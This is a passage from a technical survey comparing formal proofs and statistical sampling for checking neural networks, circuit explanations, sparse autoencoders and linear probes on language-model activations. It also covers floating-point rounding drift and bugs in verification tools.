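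Exact counting is generally harder than finding one failure, so NPAQ approximates the count. The user chooses a tolerance, such as a factor of 1.8, and a confidence level. The reported count is then within that factor of the true count with at least the chosen probability. Approximate counters typically work by adding random conditions such as "an odd number of these bits are on", each of which removes about half the solutions. Once few enough solutions remain to list, the counter multiplies their number by 2ᵐ, where m is the number of conditions added.

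This can measure very rare failures, which plain sampling would almost always miss. But it still requires solving the formula, which can take a lot of computation. Baluta's networks had one to three internal layers of 20 to 200 units each, and the solver still timed out on some queries.

For larger networks, Baluta proposes a sampling method called PROVERO. It tests whether the failure rate is below one threshold or above a slightly higher one, rather than estimating the rate exactly. It can stop early when the answer is clear, and it only needs to run the network. The guarantee is statistical, with an error probability that the user chooses.

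Baluta also shows that choosing a classifier by its failure rate can give a different result from choosing by the distance to its nearest failure, the robust radius. A classifier may have a large robust radius but give wrong answers throughout most of the surrounding ball. Another with one failure close by and very few others has a smaller robust radius but a lower failure rate.

### Probabilistic certificates

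*Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli, 2025) combines sampling with the bounding methods of the previous section. Guaranteed bounds are often loose, so the method draws random points from the domain, records each unit's smallest and largest values, and uses these to construct tighter bounds on the output.

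Marzari and colleagues start from a result that Samuel Wilks published in 1942. Applied to the smallest value alone, it uses the same calculation as a sample with no failures. After about 4,600 independent draws, we can be 99% confident that at most 0.1% of further draws will fall below the smallest value seen. Because this doesn't limit how far below that value a draw might fall, Marzari and colleagues add bounds on the size of the error.

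With at least 99% confidence, a probabilistic method certified radii up to 3.31 and 2.26 times larger than those of two earlier probabilistic methods, and up to 3.62 times larger than those of worst-case analysis. Worst-case analysis gives a stronger guarantee because it allows no exceptions, so a user who needs protection against every point in the ball can't substitute the larger probabilistic radius.

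Probabilistic certificates can also be applied to language models. In *Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models*, Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues (2026) study three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, 50 times the size of the largest network in the verification benchmarks above. They consider random changes to a prompt that preserve its meaning, such as typos and different layouts. They note that randomised smoothing requires many runs of the model for each prompt, and instead derive certificates from statistics of the model's internal responses to random changes.

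They found that these changes often shift a unit's average output rather than just scattering the output around its original value. Correcting for the shift can make the model's answers more stable. A probe's score could shift in the same way, so a tester should compare both the average and the spread of the scores before and after the changes. The paper's certificates don't cover changes chosen by an adversary.

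### Worst cases and probabilities in SAFARI

Researchers have used both attacks and sampling to test interpretability tools. In *SAFARI*, Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2022) tested *attribution maps*, which mark the parts of an image that supposedly mattered most to a classifier. They looked for small changes that left the label correct but produced a very different map, and for changes that made the label wrong but left the map much the same. They called two maps inconsistent if their correlation was below 0.4.

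One study used a genetic algorithm to search for the worst case. The algorithm starts with many altered images, keeps those that change the map most, and combines and mutates them over hundreds of rounds. It doesn't need gradients, so it also works for methods that a gradient attack can't handle. On handwritten digits, with 500,000 samples for each method, the genetic search found an average worst change (mean squared error) of 1.549, against 0.271 for random sampling. As with PGD, the result is only a lower bound on the worst case.

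*Subset simulation* estimates the probability of a rare failure by breaking it into a chain of more common events. Suppose one image in ten changes the map a little, and one in ten of those changes it somewhat more. Five such steps reach an event with a probability of one in 100,000, but the tester only has to estimate five probabilities of about 10%. In one study, subset simulation needed 15,000 runs to estimate the probability of a type of failure that occurs roughly five times in a million, where plain sampling would have needed 11 million for the same precision.

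The results for networks trained to resist attacks show why both random sampling and deliberate search matter. For digits, this training reduced the typical probability that random noise would produce an inconsistent map from about 2% to less than one in a trillion (averaging the logarithms over 100 images). Yet the genetic search still found changes that lowered the correlation to 0.21 on average, well below the limit of 0.4.

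### Comparing evidence by coverage

The *coverage* of a proof is the share of ordinary use that falls inside its domain D. Since every failure occurs either inside or outside D,

P(failure) = P(inside D) × P(failure inside D) + P(outside D) × P(failure outside D)

where "P(failure inside D)" means the failure rate among cases inside D, and likewise for outside. A proof makes the first product zero. The overall failure rate is therefore at most the probability of leaving D, even if the probe fails every time it does so. If we also have n clean draws from outside D, we can replace that pessimistic assumption with 3/n:

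| Evidence | Upper bound on the failure rate in ordinary use |
|---|---|
| Proof covering 2% of use | 98% |
| Proof covering 99.9% of use | 0.1% |
| 3,000 clean draws from all use | about 0.1%, with 95% confidence |
| Proof covering 90% of use, plus 3,000 clean draws from the rest | about 0.01%, with 95% confidence |

The last figure is 10% × 0.1%. Sampling alone would need about 30,000 clean draws to reach the same bound. The tester may still have to collect about 30,000 cases to find 3,000 outside D, but needs the right answer only for those 3,000, which saves a lot of work if people have to label each case by hand.

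If the proof covers only 2% of use, the same 3,000 draws from outside D give a bound of 0.098%, barely below the 0.1% from sampling alone. A small ball around one recorded activation may cover almost none of a language model's ordinary use, and a proof about it would then add almost nothing to what we know about the average failure rate.

Coverage is usually an estimate. If 3,000 of 30,000 sampled cases lie outside D, the true share could plausibly be 10.3% instead of 10%, which barely changes the result. A change in how people use the system could matter far more. If it raised the share of cases outside D from 10% to 50%, the combined bound would rise from 0.01% to 0.05%, provided the failure rate outside D stayed the same. If the new cases were also of a different kind, the old sample would give no bound on how often the probe fails on them.

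### The case for proof and the case for testing

In *Why Testing AI for Safety Is Necessary — But Still Not Enough*, Somani (2026) argues that companies are wrong to think testing is enough to make AI safe. He writes that an AI system has infinitely many possible inputs, so even a huge test suite is a "rounding error". A proof can rule out a whole class of failures within a stated boundary, whereas tests only show what happened in the cases someone tried.

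The 3/n bound on the failure rate doesn't depend on the size of the input space, so 3,000 clean draws give the same bound whether there are a million possible inputs or 10⁴⁷⁰. The "rounding error" argument therefore doesn't work against claims about failure rates. It is much stronger when a single failure is very harmful. If a probe screens ten million prompts a day, a failure rate of 0.1% means 10,000 failures a day. Showing by sampling that there is less than one a day on average would take about 30 million clean draws.

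Somani's example is Robodebt, an Australian government system that sent out false debt notices because of a flawed assumption about averaging people's income. This seems a poor example of a rare failure, because a flaw that affects many people should show up in a modest random sample if testers work out the correct debt in each case. A proof would also have required someone to specify what a correct debt was.

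Marzari and colleagues argue against relying on proof alone. They say formal methods scale poorly and give no useful information about changes larger than the certified radius. These methods also treat all violations alike, so a single failing input invalidates a whole region, even if ordinary users would almost never encounter that input. *Stop Walking in Circles!* also treats exact verification of image classifiers as generally intractable and uses attacks instead. Verifying a whole language model is even harder.

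Somani doesn't dispute this for global claims. He calls it a "category error" to expect formal methods to show that a system will never do anything bad. The practical disagreement is therefore about whether narrower proofs are worth having. For ordinary use, that depends on how much they cover, which can be enough without being everything. If one 20-bit string makes a probe fail, we can exclude it from the domain and try to prove the claim for the other 1,048,575. The revised claim covers more than 99.9999% of uniform draws, which answers much of the complaint about isolated violations.

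An average failure rate, whether from sampling or coverage, does not protect against an attacker who knows about the excluded string. A proof protects the inputs in D, even if they make up only 2% of ordinary use, but the attacker can choose an input from the other 98% unless the system rejects it.

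## Proofs and sampling compared on circuit explanations

The closest evidence on how proof and sampling compare for probes comes from experiments on circuits. These experiments measure how often an explanation that looked right on a few examples was wrong on inputs very close to those examples.

### Checking a circuit against its model

Hadad and colleagues wanted to know whether a circuit's output stays close to the full network's output for every input near a given one. A verifier normally takes a single network, so they combine the circuit and the full network into one, using a *siamese encoding*. One half is the full network, and the other is a copy in which every component outside the circuit has a fixed value, usually 0. Both halves receive the same input, and the verifier checks whether their scores for the correct class can ever differ by more than a tolerance δ.

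For example, suppose a model has one input x and two ReLU units, h₁ = max(x, 0) and h₂ = max(x − 1, 0), and outputs h₁ + h₂. The proposed circuit keeps h₁ and sets h₂ to 0. At x = 0.9, h₂ is already 0, so a test at that point finds that the model and the circuit both output 0.9. At x = 1.4, the model outputs 1.8 and the circuit outputs 1.4. If the domain is every x within 0.5 of 0.9 and δ is 0.3, x = 1.4 is a counterexample and the claim is false. If the domain is every x within 0.3 of 0.9, the largest difference is 0.2 and the claim is true.

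Hadad and colleagues call this property *input robustness*. Its weakness is that it sets the components outside the circuit to 0, an arbitrary value that the network may never produce. Their second property, *patching robustness*, avoids this by giving those components the values they take in the full network on a nearby input z, while the circuit runs on the original input x. The claim has to hold for every such z. In the example, x stays at 0.9 and z ranges from 0.4 to 1.4, so h₂ can be anything from 0 to 0.4, and the circuit's output can be wrong by up to 0.4.

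The same construction would work for a probe. The two halves would share the layers below the probe and then separate, one continuing into the probe and the other into the network's remaining layers. The property to verify could be that the probe fires whenever the network gives a certain output. Cheng and colleagues asked a question of this kind about right-hand bends.

### Removing components one at a time

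To find a circuit, Hadad and colleagues start with the whole network and try to remove each component once, working from the last layers to the first. They keep a removal if the remaining network still meets the criterion. They compare two versions of this search. The sampling version checks the criterion on three test images of the same class. The provable version uses the verifier α,β-CROWN to check whether the criterion holds for every permitted change to those images, with up to 45 seconds of branch and bound per query. It removes a component only after a proof, so the component stays if the query times out.

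A circuit found this way may not be the smallest possible. In the toy network from the first section, which combines six nodes by exclusive or and returns x₂, one working circuit consists of a node that computes x₂ and two nodes that both compute x₁. Removing any one of these nodes breaks the circuit, which makes it *locally minimal*. But the two copies of x₁ cancel out, so removing both leaves a circuit that still works. A *subset-minimal* circuit contains no smaller working circuit, and a *cardinally minimal* one has the fewest components of any working circuit.

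One pass of the search finds a subset-minimal circuit if adding components to a working circuit never breaks it. Hadad and colleagues prove that this property holds when the criterion requires both kinds of robustness, the patching domain includes the input domain, and any mixture of activations from different inputs is also reachable. The last condition is strong. The small probe from the first section violates it, because (1, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1) are both reachable, but combining the first two entries of the former with the last entry of the latter gives (1, 0, 1), which no input produces. So a circuit in a real network may be proven robust without being subset-minimal.

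### How often sampling accepted a bad circuit

The experiments used four small image networks. In the table, ε is the largest change allowed to each pixel value, and "robust" is the share of sampled circuits that later passed the formal check for input robustness. Sizes and times are averages.

| Dataset | Components | ε | Sampled: time | Sampled: size | Sampled: robust | Proved: time | Proved: size |
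|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 72 | 0.015 | 0.23 s | 16.5 | 46.5% | 2,971 s | 19.2 |
| MNIST (digits) | 34 | 0.010 | 0.31 s | 12.6 | 19.2% | 612 s | 15.8 |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 48 | 0.001 | 0.11 s | 28.9 | 27.6% | 991 s | 29.6 |
| TaxiNet (runway images) | 8 | 0.005 | 0.01 s | 5.8 | 9.5% | 180 s | 6.8 |

Hadad and colleagues report that 100% of the proved circuits were robust, which follows from the acceptance rule because the search never removes anything without a proof. The more important result is that more than half of the CIFAR-10 circuits and about 90% of the TaxiNet circuits accepted by sampling failed the formal check. These percentages exclude sampled circuits whose check timed out (1% for CIFAR-10 and MNIST, 1.6% for GTSRB and 5% for TaxiNet). Even if all the undecided TaxiNet circuits were robust, the share of sampled TaxiNet circuits that are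 robust would rise to only about 14%.

With proofs, finding a circuit on CIFAR-10 took about 50 minutes instead of a quarter of a second, or roughly 13,000 times as long.

But the sampling version was a very weak test because it checked only the three images and nothing around them. Even three passing random draws from the surrounding region would show only, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate there was below 63%. A failed check means a counterexample exists, and a gradient attack might have found many of these counterexamples in seconds. The comparison doesn't include a search that uses an attack as its test, so we can't tell how many of the failures only a verifier would catch.

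Finding a circuit by sampling and verifying only the final result would also take less computation. On CIFAR-10, nearly half of the sampled circuits passed that single check, so proving every removal was unnecessary for them if the aim was just a robust circuit. The search that proves each removal could then be kept for the rest.

The failure rate also depends heavily on the property being checked. In the table, a CIFAR-10 or MNIST circuit fails if its score for the correct class can differ from the model's by more than 2. On MNIST, Hadad and colleagues also tried a criterion closer to the final decision, which requires the correct class to stay ahead of the runner-up by at least half its original margin. 73% of the sampled circuits were robust by that measure, compared with 19.2% under the table's criterion. When they instead required all ten scores to stay within 4 of the model's, only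 6% were robust. Someone verifying a probe can similarly choose to prove that its score hardly moves or that it stays on the same side of the threshold, which is usually the property that matters for an alarm.

Increasing ε makes the guarantee stronger but can make the explanation less useful. When ε for MNIST rose from 0.005 to 0.05, the share of sampled circuits that were robust fell from 46% to zero. The proved circuits grew from 14.5 neurons to 28.8 out of 34, and a circuit that contains 85% of the network doesn't explain much.

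### Patching and an empty circuit

For patching robustness, Hadad and colleagues compared the provable search with two common practices, setting the missing components to 0 or to their average values. Between 33% and 63% of the circuits found with these practices passed the formal check. The provable search took from about 3 minutes per circuit on TaxiNet to 90 minutes on CIFAR-10.

On CIFAR-10, timeouts removed 31% of the cases. Among the rest, 46.4% of the circuits found by setting components to 0 were robust. If the cases that timed out are included, the true share could be anywhere from 32% to 63%. The proved circuits kept 65.6 of the 72 components on average, so they simplified the network very little.

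On MNIST, though, the proved circuits were smaller than the others, with 17.0 neurons compared with 20.0 and 19.2. A stricter test of robustness doesn't always require a larger circuit, because the methods also differ in the values they give the missing components, and realistic values can disturb the output less than zeros do.

In a further experiment on single digit images, Hadad and colleagues required both kinds of robustness and looked for the smallest possible circuit. They first searched for small sets of components whose removal breaks the full network. If adding components never breaks a working circuit (the property described above), every working circuit must contain at least one component from each set. The size of the smallest collection that does so is then a lower bound on circuit size. In some runs, the simple one-pass search had already found a circuit of that size. But even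 with sets of at most three components, the method took thousands of queries per image.

One run returned an empty circuit because the criterion was loose enough for a circuit with no components to satisfy it. Hadad and colleagues excluded that run from their results. Users could learn nothing from the circuit's guarantee, as with the probe that always abstains.

### When bounds are faster than sampling

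Proof doesn't always take thousands of times longer than sampling. *Don't Lie to Me!* (Fel, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2023) introduced EVA, a method for making attribution maps, the kind of explanation that Huang and colleagues tested in *SAFARI*. Most such methods alter the image many times and record how the score changes, whereas EVA uses bound propagation to cover all permitted changes at once.

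EVA begins with the *adversarial overlap*, the largest amount by which any permitted change to the image can push a wrong class's score above that of the predicted class. It computes a guaranteed upper bound on this overlap, then holds one region of the image fixed, lets everything else change as before, and computes the bound again. If the bound drops sharply, the region gets a high importance score, because changes there caused much of the overlap.

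Fel and colleagues compared EVA with ten other methods. One of them, RISE, samples random masks, and another, Greedy-AS, runs gradient attacks:

| Method | 500 maps, MNIST | 500 maps, CIFAR-10 | 100 maps, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| EVA | 1.3 s | 12.7 s | 6,454 s |
| RISE | 2.3 s | 20.5 s | 1,215 s |
| Greedy-AS | 335 s | 4,618 s | 180,056 s |

On the two small datasets, EVA was faster than both because it uses the bounds as computed and never splits the problem into cases.

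However, the guarantee covers the two bounds but not their difference, which is the importance score. Suppose holding a region fixed lowers the true overlap from 2 to 1, a drop of 1. Valid upper bounds of 5 and 4.5 would give a drop of 0.5, and valid bounds of 5 and 2 would give a drop of 3. EVA does search the whole set of changes, as Fel and colleagues say, but it can still rank regions wrongly if the bounds are loose.

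Their own results partly support this. On MNIST, the tightest bounding method gave the best maps on all four of their measures, by a wide margin on three. They conclude that tighter bounds bring higher scores, but a method with an average bound of 2.66 did slightly worse on all four measures than plain interval propagation, whose average bound was looser, at 4.58.

EVA also loses its guarantee on ImageNet, a dataset of larger photographs. There, Fel and colleagues sample altered images, record the range of values at a late layer, and propagate bounds only from that layer onward. An unsampled image may produce values outside that range, as with the ranges Cheng and colleagues recorded for a car's steering network. Even without the guarantee, EVA took about five times as long as RISE.

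### Redesigning a language model for proof

The networks discussed so far are tiny image classifiers. Somani, whose exhaustive check of an 8,000-parameter language model was described in the first section, also worked at the scale of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. In the abstract of the first version of his paper, from May 2026, he wrote that direct verification at this scale remained intractable. In a later version, he reports a verified circuit in a GPT-2-sized model, and checking the circuit took 66.61 seconds.

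Both statements are correct, because Somani changed the model between them. A standard transformer contains several operations that are awkward for a solver, and he replaced or removed them:

- The attention mechanism uses softmax, which involves exponentials, to decide how much weight to give each earlier token. He replaced it with *sparsemax*, which is piecewise linear and can set weights to exactly 0.
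- He replaced GELU, a smooth curve, with LeakyReLU, which is like ReLU but multiplies negative numbers by a small constant instead of turning them into 0.
- Normalisation divides each activation by a measure of its own spread. He first tried a piecewise-linear substitute, but it made the model worse at predicting text and sometimes left the solver unable to decide. He then removed normalisation altogether by gradually replacing it with fixed scaling while training continued.

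Attention computes its scores by multiplying one set of unknown numbers by another, and in a model with 768 numbers per activation, the resulting formulas were still too hard. Somani therefore replaced two attention heads (units that each move information between tokens) with short programs that choose which tokens to attend to by simple rules about the tokens' identity and position.

At first he retrained the whole model around these programs. The model learned to close quotation marks perfectly, but he could then delete both programs without changing any decision, so it no longer depended on them. In the successful version, he froze everything else and trained only the programs' output weights. He calls the procedure *verified distillation*.

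The final circuit has three connections. Token embeddings feed the first layer's feed-forward block (the part that processes each token separately), which feeds one program head, which feeds the scores for the two kinds of quotation mark. Over a fixed list of 1,280 prompts, half for each kind, Somani verified that:

- the circuit chooses the right mark on every prompt
- irrelevant changes to the text don't affect the choice
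- removing any one of the three connections causes errors, on 640 prompts in each case
- no change of up to 0.01 in each entry of the final activation alters the choice.

The solver did no measurable searching, because for a given prompt the program fixes where the head attends, and exact arithmetic shows which side of zero each LeakyReLU input is on. Only a calculation with fractions remains. His earlier method, which kept all the intermediate steps in the formula, took about 494 seconds to build the formula for a single prompt, or roughly a week for all 1,280.

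The robustness result is the most relevant to probes. Without normalisation, the score for each mark is linear in the final activation, and so is the difference between the two scores. The model therefore chooses between the marks exactly as a linear probe would, and Somani uses the same dual-norm formula for the certified radius. The radii ranged from 0.015 to 0.036. Such a radius is just as easy to compute for a linear probe on an unmodified model, but verifying the layers before the final activation required the redesign.

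So the 66.61 seconds covers only the last step. Before that, removing normalisation took 5,000 training steps on about 1.3 billion tokens, followed by the search for programs and the calibration. The finished model is also slightly worse at predicting ordinary text, with a perplexity (lower is better) of 25.57, compared with 24.67 before he installed the programs. The later version of the paper says that "we must build the object we can verify" and still describes direct encoding of ordinary neural circuits at this scale as intractable.

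### What the quote circuit does and doesn't cover

Somani doesn't claim that the original attention head follows the program, or that the circuit is right on prompts outside the list. The solver found that the claim fails on a short synthetic input outside the list.

He also tested how much the model needs the two heads that he replaced. Before he installed any programs, the model without normalisation still chose the right mark on 1,256 of the 1,280 prompts with both heads switched off. It had another route to the answer, which remains after the replacement. The proof therefore covers one mechanism that produces the behaviour, but the full model mostly doesn't need that mechanism.

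Somani first looked for circuits in the trained model without installing any programs, and tested each on prompts he hadn't used to find it. For a similar task, choosing the right closing bracket, the circuits were perfect on the prompts he used to select them. On new prompts, the first was right on 247 of 256, and the second, selected on twice as many prompts, was right on 255 of 256. A third was right on all 512 new prompts, but only because it had 340 connections and included all 144 attention heads. A quote circuit with 17 connections missed one prompt in 512. He then merged all 1,280 prompts into the list he used for programs, training and verification, so none were left to test the final circuit.

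These failures are as much evidence for testing as for proof, because fresh prompts exposed them without a solver. They might have stayed hidden if he had kept testing on the original data. That can easily happen. An early version of his test set seemed to contain 128 prompts but had only 16, each repeated eight times.

For circuits that are too hard to encode, Somani offers a weaker method. He trains a small ReLU network as a surrogate for the circuit, checks that the two agree over a bounded set of inputs, and uses a solver to check whether a proposed program always agrees with the surrogate. To apply the result to the original model, we also have to know that the circuit agrees with the model and that the surrogate agrees with the circuit.

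On a bracket-counting task, the solver proved that the program and the surrogate agree. On a quote task, it found a counterexample, a quotation mark between two exclamation marks. The circuit and the surrogate both chose a single quote for that input, but the program chose a double quote. The program had agreed with the circuit on 100% of the examples used to select the program. Finding such counterexamples is a good use for a solver even when a full proof is out of reach.

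### When the explanation reads a stand-in

Hadad and colleagues, and Somani in his direct method, study a network's own components. Much work on larger language models instead interprets a stand-in for those components, because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A *sparse autoencoder* converts an activation into a much longer list of features, only a few of which are active at once, and then rebuilds the activation from them. A *transcoder* uses the same kind of features to approximate the output of one of the network's feed-forward blocks. Researchers give the features labels such as "dangerous pathogens" and read them as an account of what the model is doing.

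Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested nine such stand-ins for five language models. They paraphrased sentences and compared the 20 most active features before and after. They measured overlap as the number of features in both sets divided by the number in either, so two sets that share ten features score 10/30, or 0.33. When the paraphrase replaced one word with a synonym, the overlap at the worst layer ranged from 0.27 to 0.70 across the stand-ins. When another language model rephrased the whole sentence, it ranged from 0.05, meaning about two of the 20 features stayed the same, to 0.38.

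This doesn't prove that the stand-ins are wrong. A paraphrase can change what the model itself computes, and an accurate stand-in would then have to change too. Ladner and Althoff found that replacing even a single word changed the model's next-token prediction 21% of the time. A bad stand-in could also get a perfect overlap by always showing the same features.

They therefore also measure how far the stand-in can be from what it imitates. As in the siamese encoding, a combined network computes the difference between the two, and a verifier proves an upper bound on its largest entry over a set of activations. Attacks provide a lower bound on the same maximum. For GPT-2, both bounds rose in later layers, so loose proofs can't explain all of the increase. At layer 1, the proved upper bound for the autoencoder was typically below 1, but paraphrasing a sentence could change the activation by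 about as much.

Training with verification in mind reduced the proved limit by about 90% for an autoencoder at layer 6. Even so, Ladner and Althoff could prove for only two or three of the top 20 features that they would stay in place. They attribute this mainly to the model's own sensitivity to paraphrases. That explanation seems plausible, but the sensitivity is hard to separate from looseness in the proof.

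The domain is again a weak point. No verifier can yet compute the reachable set of the permitted paraphrases for a whole language model, so Ladner and Althoff sample paraphrases and use the region between the resulting activations as the domain, though other paraphrases may fall outside it. They propose to verify the model one block at a time and show that each block's possible outputs lie inside the next block's domain. At layer 6 of GPT-2, their current domain is about five times too small for this.

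If a probe reads an activation rebuilt by an autoencoder, a limit of δ on the error in each entry means that the probe's score can be wrong by up to δ‖w‖∗, where ‖w‖∗ is again the sum of the absolute values of the weights. GPT-2's activations have 768 entries, so if every weight is 0.1 in size and δ is 1, the score could be wrong by up to 76.8. The probe's classification is then guaranteed to be the same for the original activation only if the score is more than 76.8 away from the threshold. Reducing δ by 90% lowers the required margin to 7.7. A probe trained on the original activation doesn't have this problem.

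## From the verified model to the running system

Even a proof about the network itself, rather than a stand-in, describes a mathematical function, usually in exact arithmetic. The probe an operator relies on is a program that rounds its numbers and may run on different hardware from one day to the next. Someone may also have altered the weights since the verifier ran. The verifier is also a program and has its own bugs.

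### Rounding

Suppose a linear probe has four weights, all equal to 1, and a threshold of 0.5. For the activation (100, 0.4, 0.4, −100), the exact score is 0.8, so the probe fires. The score exceeds the threshold by 0.3, so the certified radius in maximum-coordinate distance is 0.3/4 = 0.075.

Now run the probe on a machine that keeps only three significant digits and adds from left to right:

- 100 + 0.4 = 100.4, which rounds to 100
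- 100 + 0.4 again rounds to 100
- 100 − 100 = 0

The machine computes a score of 0 and the probe does not fire, even though the activation is unchanged. If the machine had cancelled the two large numbers first, it would have computed 0.8. The proof is correct, but it applies to the exact sum, not to the machine's calculation.

Real computers keep more digits but have the same problem. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in language models, neighbouring numbers between 128 and 256 are 1 apart, so adding 0.4 to 128 has no effect. On a graphics processor (GPU), the order of the additions often depends on the batch size, which is the number of requests the GPU processes together. A prompt's score can therefore depend on how many other requests are in its batch.

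Rounding can even break a property of a single operation. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, give the example of SoftSign, which some networks use in place of ReLU. It computes x/(|x| + 1). In exact arithmetic, a larger input never gives a smaller output. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, an input of 15 gives 0.9375, but an input about 0.000003 larger gives 0.93749994.

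We could avoid this gap by verifying the program instead of the function. Manino and colleagues tested eight tools that analyse software with its actual rounding. They wrote 912 C programs with known correct answers, ranging from single operations to whole networks of up to 170,000 parameters. On average, the tools gave a correct verdict on 11% of the programs and a wrong one on 3%, and left the rest undecided, so about a fifth of their verdicts were wrong. The tools couldn't reliably check more than one layer at a time, and giving them explicit code for functions such as tanh barely helped. Most of the tools improved a lot between 2023 and 2024, after an earlier version of the benchmark came out.

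Rounding also affects counterexamples. According to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, some inputs violated a property on one machine but not on another. The organisers therefore scored the tools twice, first requiring an exact violation and then allowing a tolerance of one millionth. The tolerance raised the number of incorrect results or missing counterexamples in the regular track from 7 to 58. These totals exclude SobolBox, which reports properties as proved on the basis of samples. Some of the additional cases may be correct proofs of properties that held by less than a millionth, but such proofs give little assurance about a system that rounds differently.

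### How far real probes move

Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, measured these effects on the language models Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-4B. Khatri ran each model with batch sizes of 4, 8 and 16 and in three number formats: float32, float16 and bfloat16, which keeps the fewest digits. Khatri trained linear and nonlinear probes to recognise positive film reviews and spam text messages under one configuration, then ran them under the others. Gemma's activations exceeded 65,504, the largest number float16 can hold, so Khatri excluded Gemma in float16, leaving 768 probes.

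In bfloat16, changing the batch size moved Llama's activation at the end of the prompt by a median of 1.3% of its length, compared with 0.17% in float16. Across all pairs of configurations, only 0.076% of the probes' verdicts at the end of the prompt changed, or about one in 1,300, and accuracy never moved by more than 0.47 percentage points. In float32, changing only the batch size changed no verdicts in 201,960 evaluations.

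Verdicts changed far more often when the probe read text that the model had generated. The models in this experiment always chose the highest-scoring next token, and when two tokens nearly tie, a rounding error can change which one is chosen. The two runs then process different text. In bfloat16, changing the batch size made the two runs diverge by the twentieth generated token in 25% of cases.

| Token the probe reads | Verdicts changed, all cases | Same text in both runs | Different text |
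|---|---|---|---|
| 5th generated | 0.87% | 0.12% | 3.75% |
| 10th generated | 1.64% | 0.13% | 7.48% |
| 20th generated | 2.76% | 0.15% | 12.87% |

"Same text" here means the tokens matched at the four positions Khatri recorded, so a few of these cases may contain different tokens between those positions.

An operator who compared only accuracy would miss most of this. At the twentieth token, accuracy changed by an average of 0.31 percentage points, while the share of verdicts that changed was about nine times as large. Nearly equal numbers of verdicts changed in each direction, with 6,671 going from "no" to "yes" and 6,813 from "yes" to "no".

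These tasks were fairly easy, and most examples lie well away from the probe's boundary. Safety probes often face harder cases, with thresholds set to keep false alarms rare. Khatri expects these probes to be more sensitive and notes that commercial services use larger batches.

### Leaving room for drift

A proof can allow for this drift if it leaves enough margin. Suppose the claim covers any change of up to ε in the activation, and the hardware moves the activation by up to another ρ. Let e be the largest rounding error in the probe's own sum. The probe still fires if

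s(h) − (ε + ρ)‖w‖∗ − e ≥ t

The earlier probe, with w = (3, −4) and a threshold of 0, has a score of 2.5 at h = (1, 0), so its certified Euclidean radius is 0.5. If we claim only that it withstands changes to h of up to 0.4, the lowest score in that ball is 2.5 − 0.4 × 5 = 0.5. That leaves room for a drift of 0.5 / 5 = 0.1 if e is negligible. Since h has length 1, this is 10% of its length, several times the median drift that Khatri measured in bfloat16.

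The formula assumes that the drift points in the worst direction. In a model with 4,096 numbers per activation, drift in a random direction would typically change the score by 1/64 as much, since 64 is the square root of 4,096. This helps explain why so few verdicts changed. The comparison is rough, though, because Khatri found that the drift was larger in directions where the activations vary more.

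If we replace ρ in the formula with a measured drift, the result is no longer a proof, because a median does not bound the largest drift and a new GPU or a larger batch may round differently. The 201,960 evaluations without a change reuse the same 1,870 test texts with different models, probes, batch sizes and token positions, so they are weaker evidence than that many independent tests would be. If we count each text as one draw, the 3/n rule gives a 95% upper bound of about 0.16% on the share of such texts with any change, but only for the configurations tested.

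We can prove a bound on the rounding error in the probe's own sum, though. A standard result in numerical analysis is that the error from adding n products in any order is at most about n × u times the sum of their absolute values, where u is the largest relative error of a single rounding. In float32, u is about 6 × 10⁻⁸, so with 4,096 weights the error is at most about 0.024% of the sum of absolute values, whatever the batch size. If the computer keeps the running total in bfloat16, n × u is 16 and the bound is useless.

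The layers below the probe are much harder to verify, because each one receives the previous layer's rounding errors and adds its own. A verifier would have to bound these errors through the whole network, and the bounds could become very loose.

A margin of this kind doesn't help once a rounding error has changed the generated text, because the probe is then applied to the activation of a different input. Khatri suggests using GPU code whose results don't depend on the batch size, or running the finished text through the model again in a fixed configuration before applying the probe.

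### Bugs in the verifier

A verifier can report a false claim as proved if it computes a bound incorrectly. For instance, if it underestimates the highest score in one branch of its search, it may discard the branch that contains the only failure. Developers can easily overlook such a bug, because a false proof looks like a true one unless someone finds a counterexample.

Manino proposed SAT ReLU, the VNN-COMP benchmark mentioned in the first section, which tests for these bugs by turning Boolean formulas with known answers into networks with one hidden layer. One such network has an input between 0 and 1 for each variable and a ReLU unit for each clause. For the clause "a or b", the unit computes max(1 − a − b, 0), which is 1 if both inputs are 0, and 0 if either input is 1. The network's first output is 1 minus the sum of these units. If every input is 0 or 1, this output equals 1 only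 when every clause holds.

Fractional inputs can make the first output 1 even when the formula is unsatisfiable. For example, every combination of bits violates one of the clauses "a or b", "a or not b", "not a or b" and "not a or not b", but if a and b are both ½, every clause unit outputs 0 and the first output is 1. The network therefore needs a second output that is positive unless all the inputs are bits. The sum of x − max(2x − 1, 0) over all inputs x works, because each term is 0 when x is 0 or 1 and positive in between. The verifier then has to determine whether any input makes the first output at least 1 and the second at most 0. If the formula is satisfiable and the verifier reports that no such input exists, the verifier has a bug.

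A verifier with a perfect score on this benchmark could still have bugs in code the benchmark doesn't test. The benchmark's networks contain only fully connected layers with ReLU units, so it couldn't have exposed the wrong bounds for averaging layers that SoundnessBench found in a library shared by two leading tools.

Singh, Sarita and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers*, check the rules a verifier uses to compute its bounds. One such rule bounds a ReLU unit from above by the straight line u(x − l)/(u − l), for an input x between a negative number l and a positive number u. If someone writes ux/(u − l) by mistake, then with l = −4 and u = 2 the upper bound at x = 2 is about 0.67, although the true output is 2.

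Their tool, ProveSound, treats l, u and x as unknowns and uses an SMT solver to look for such a case. It also represents the surrounding neurons and weights symbolically, so one successful check covers the rule in networks of any architecture. Researchers have usually proved these rules by hand, which takes much time and expertise.

ProveSound checks a mathematical specification of the rules, written in a special language, rather than the software that applies them, so a programmer can still implement a sound rule incorrectly. Singh and colleagues explain that libraries such as auto_LiRPA, which α,β-CROWN is built on, are large bodies of general-purpose code that would be hard to verify directly.

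### Proofs that another program can check

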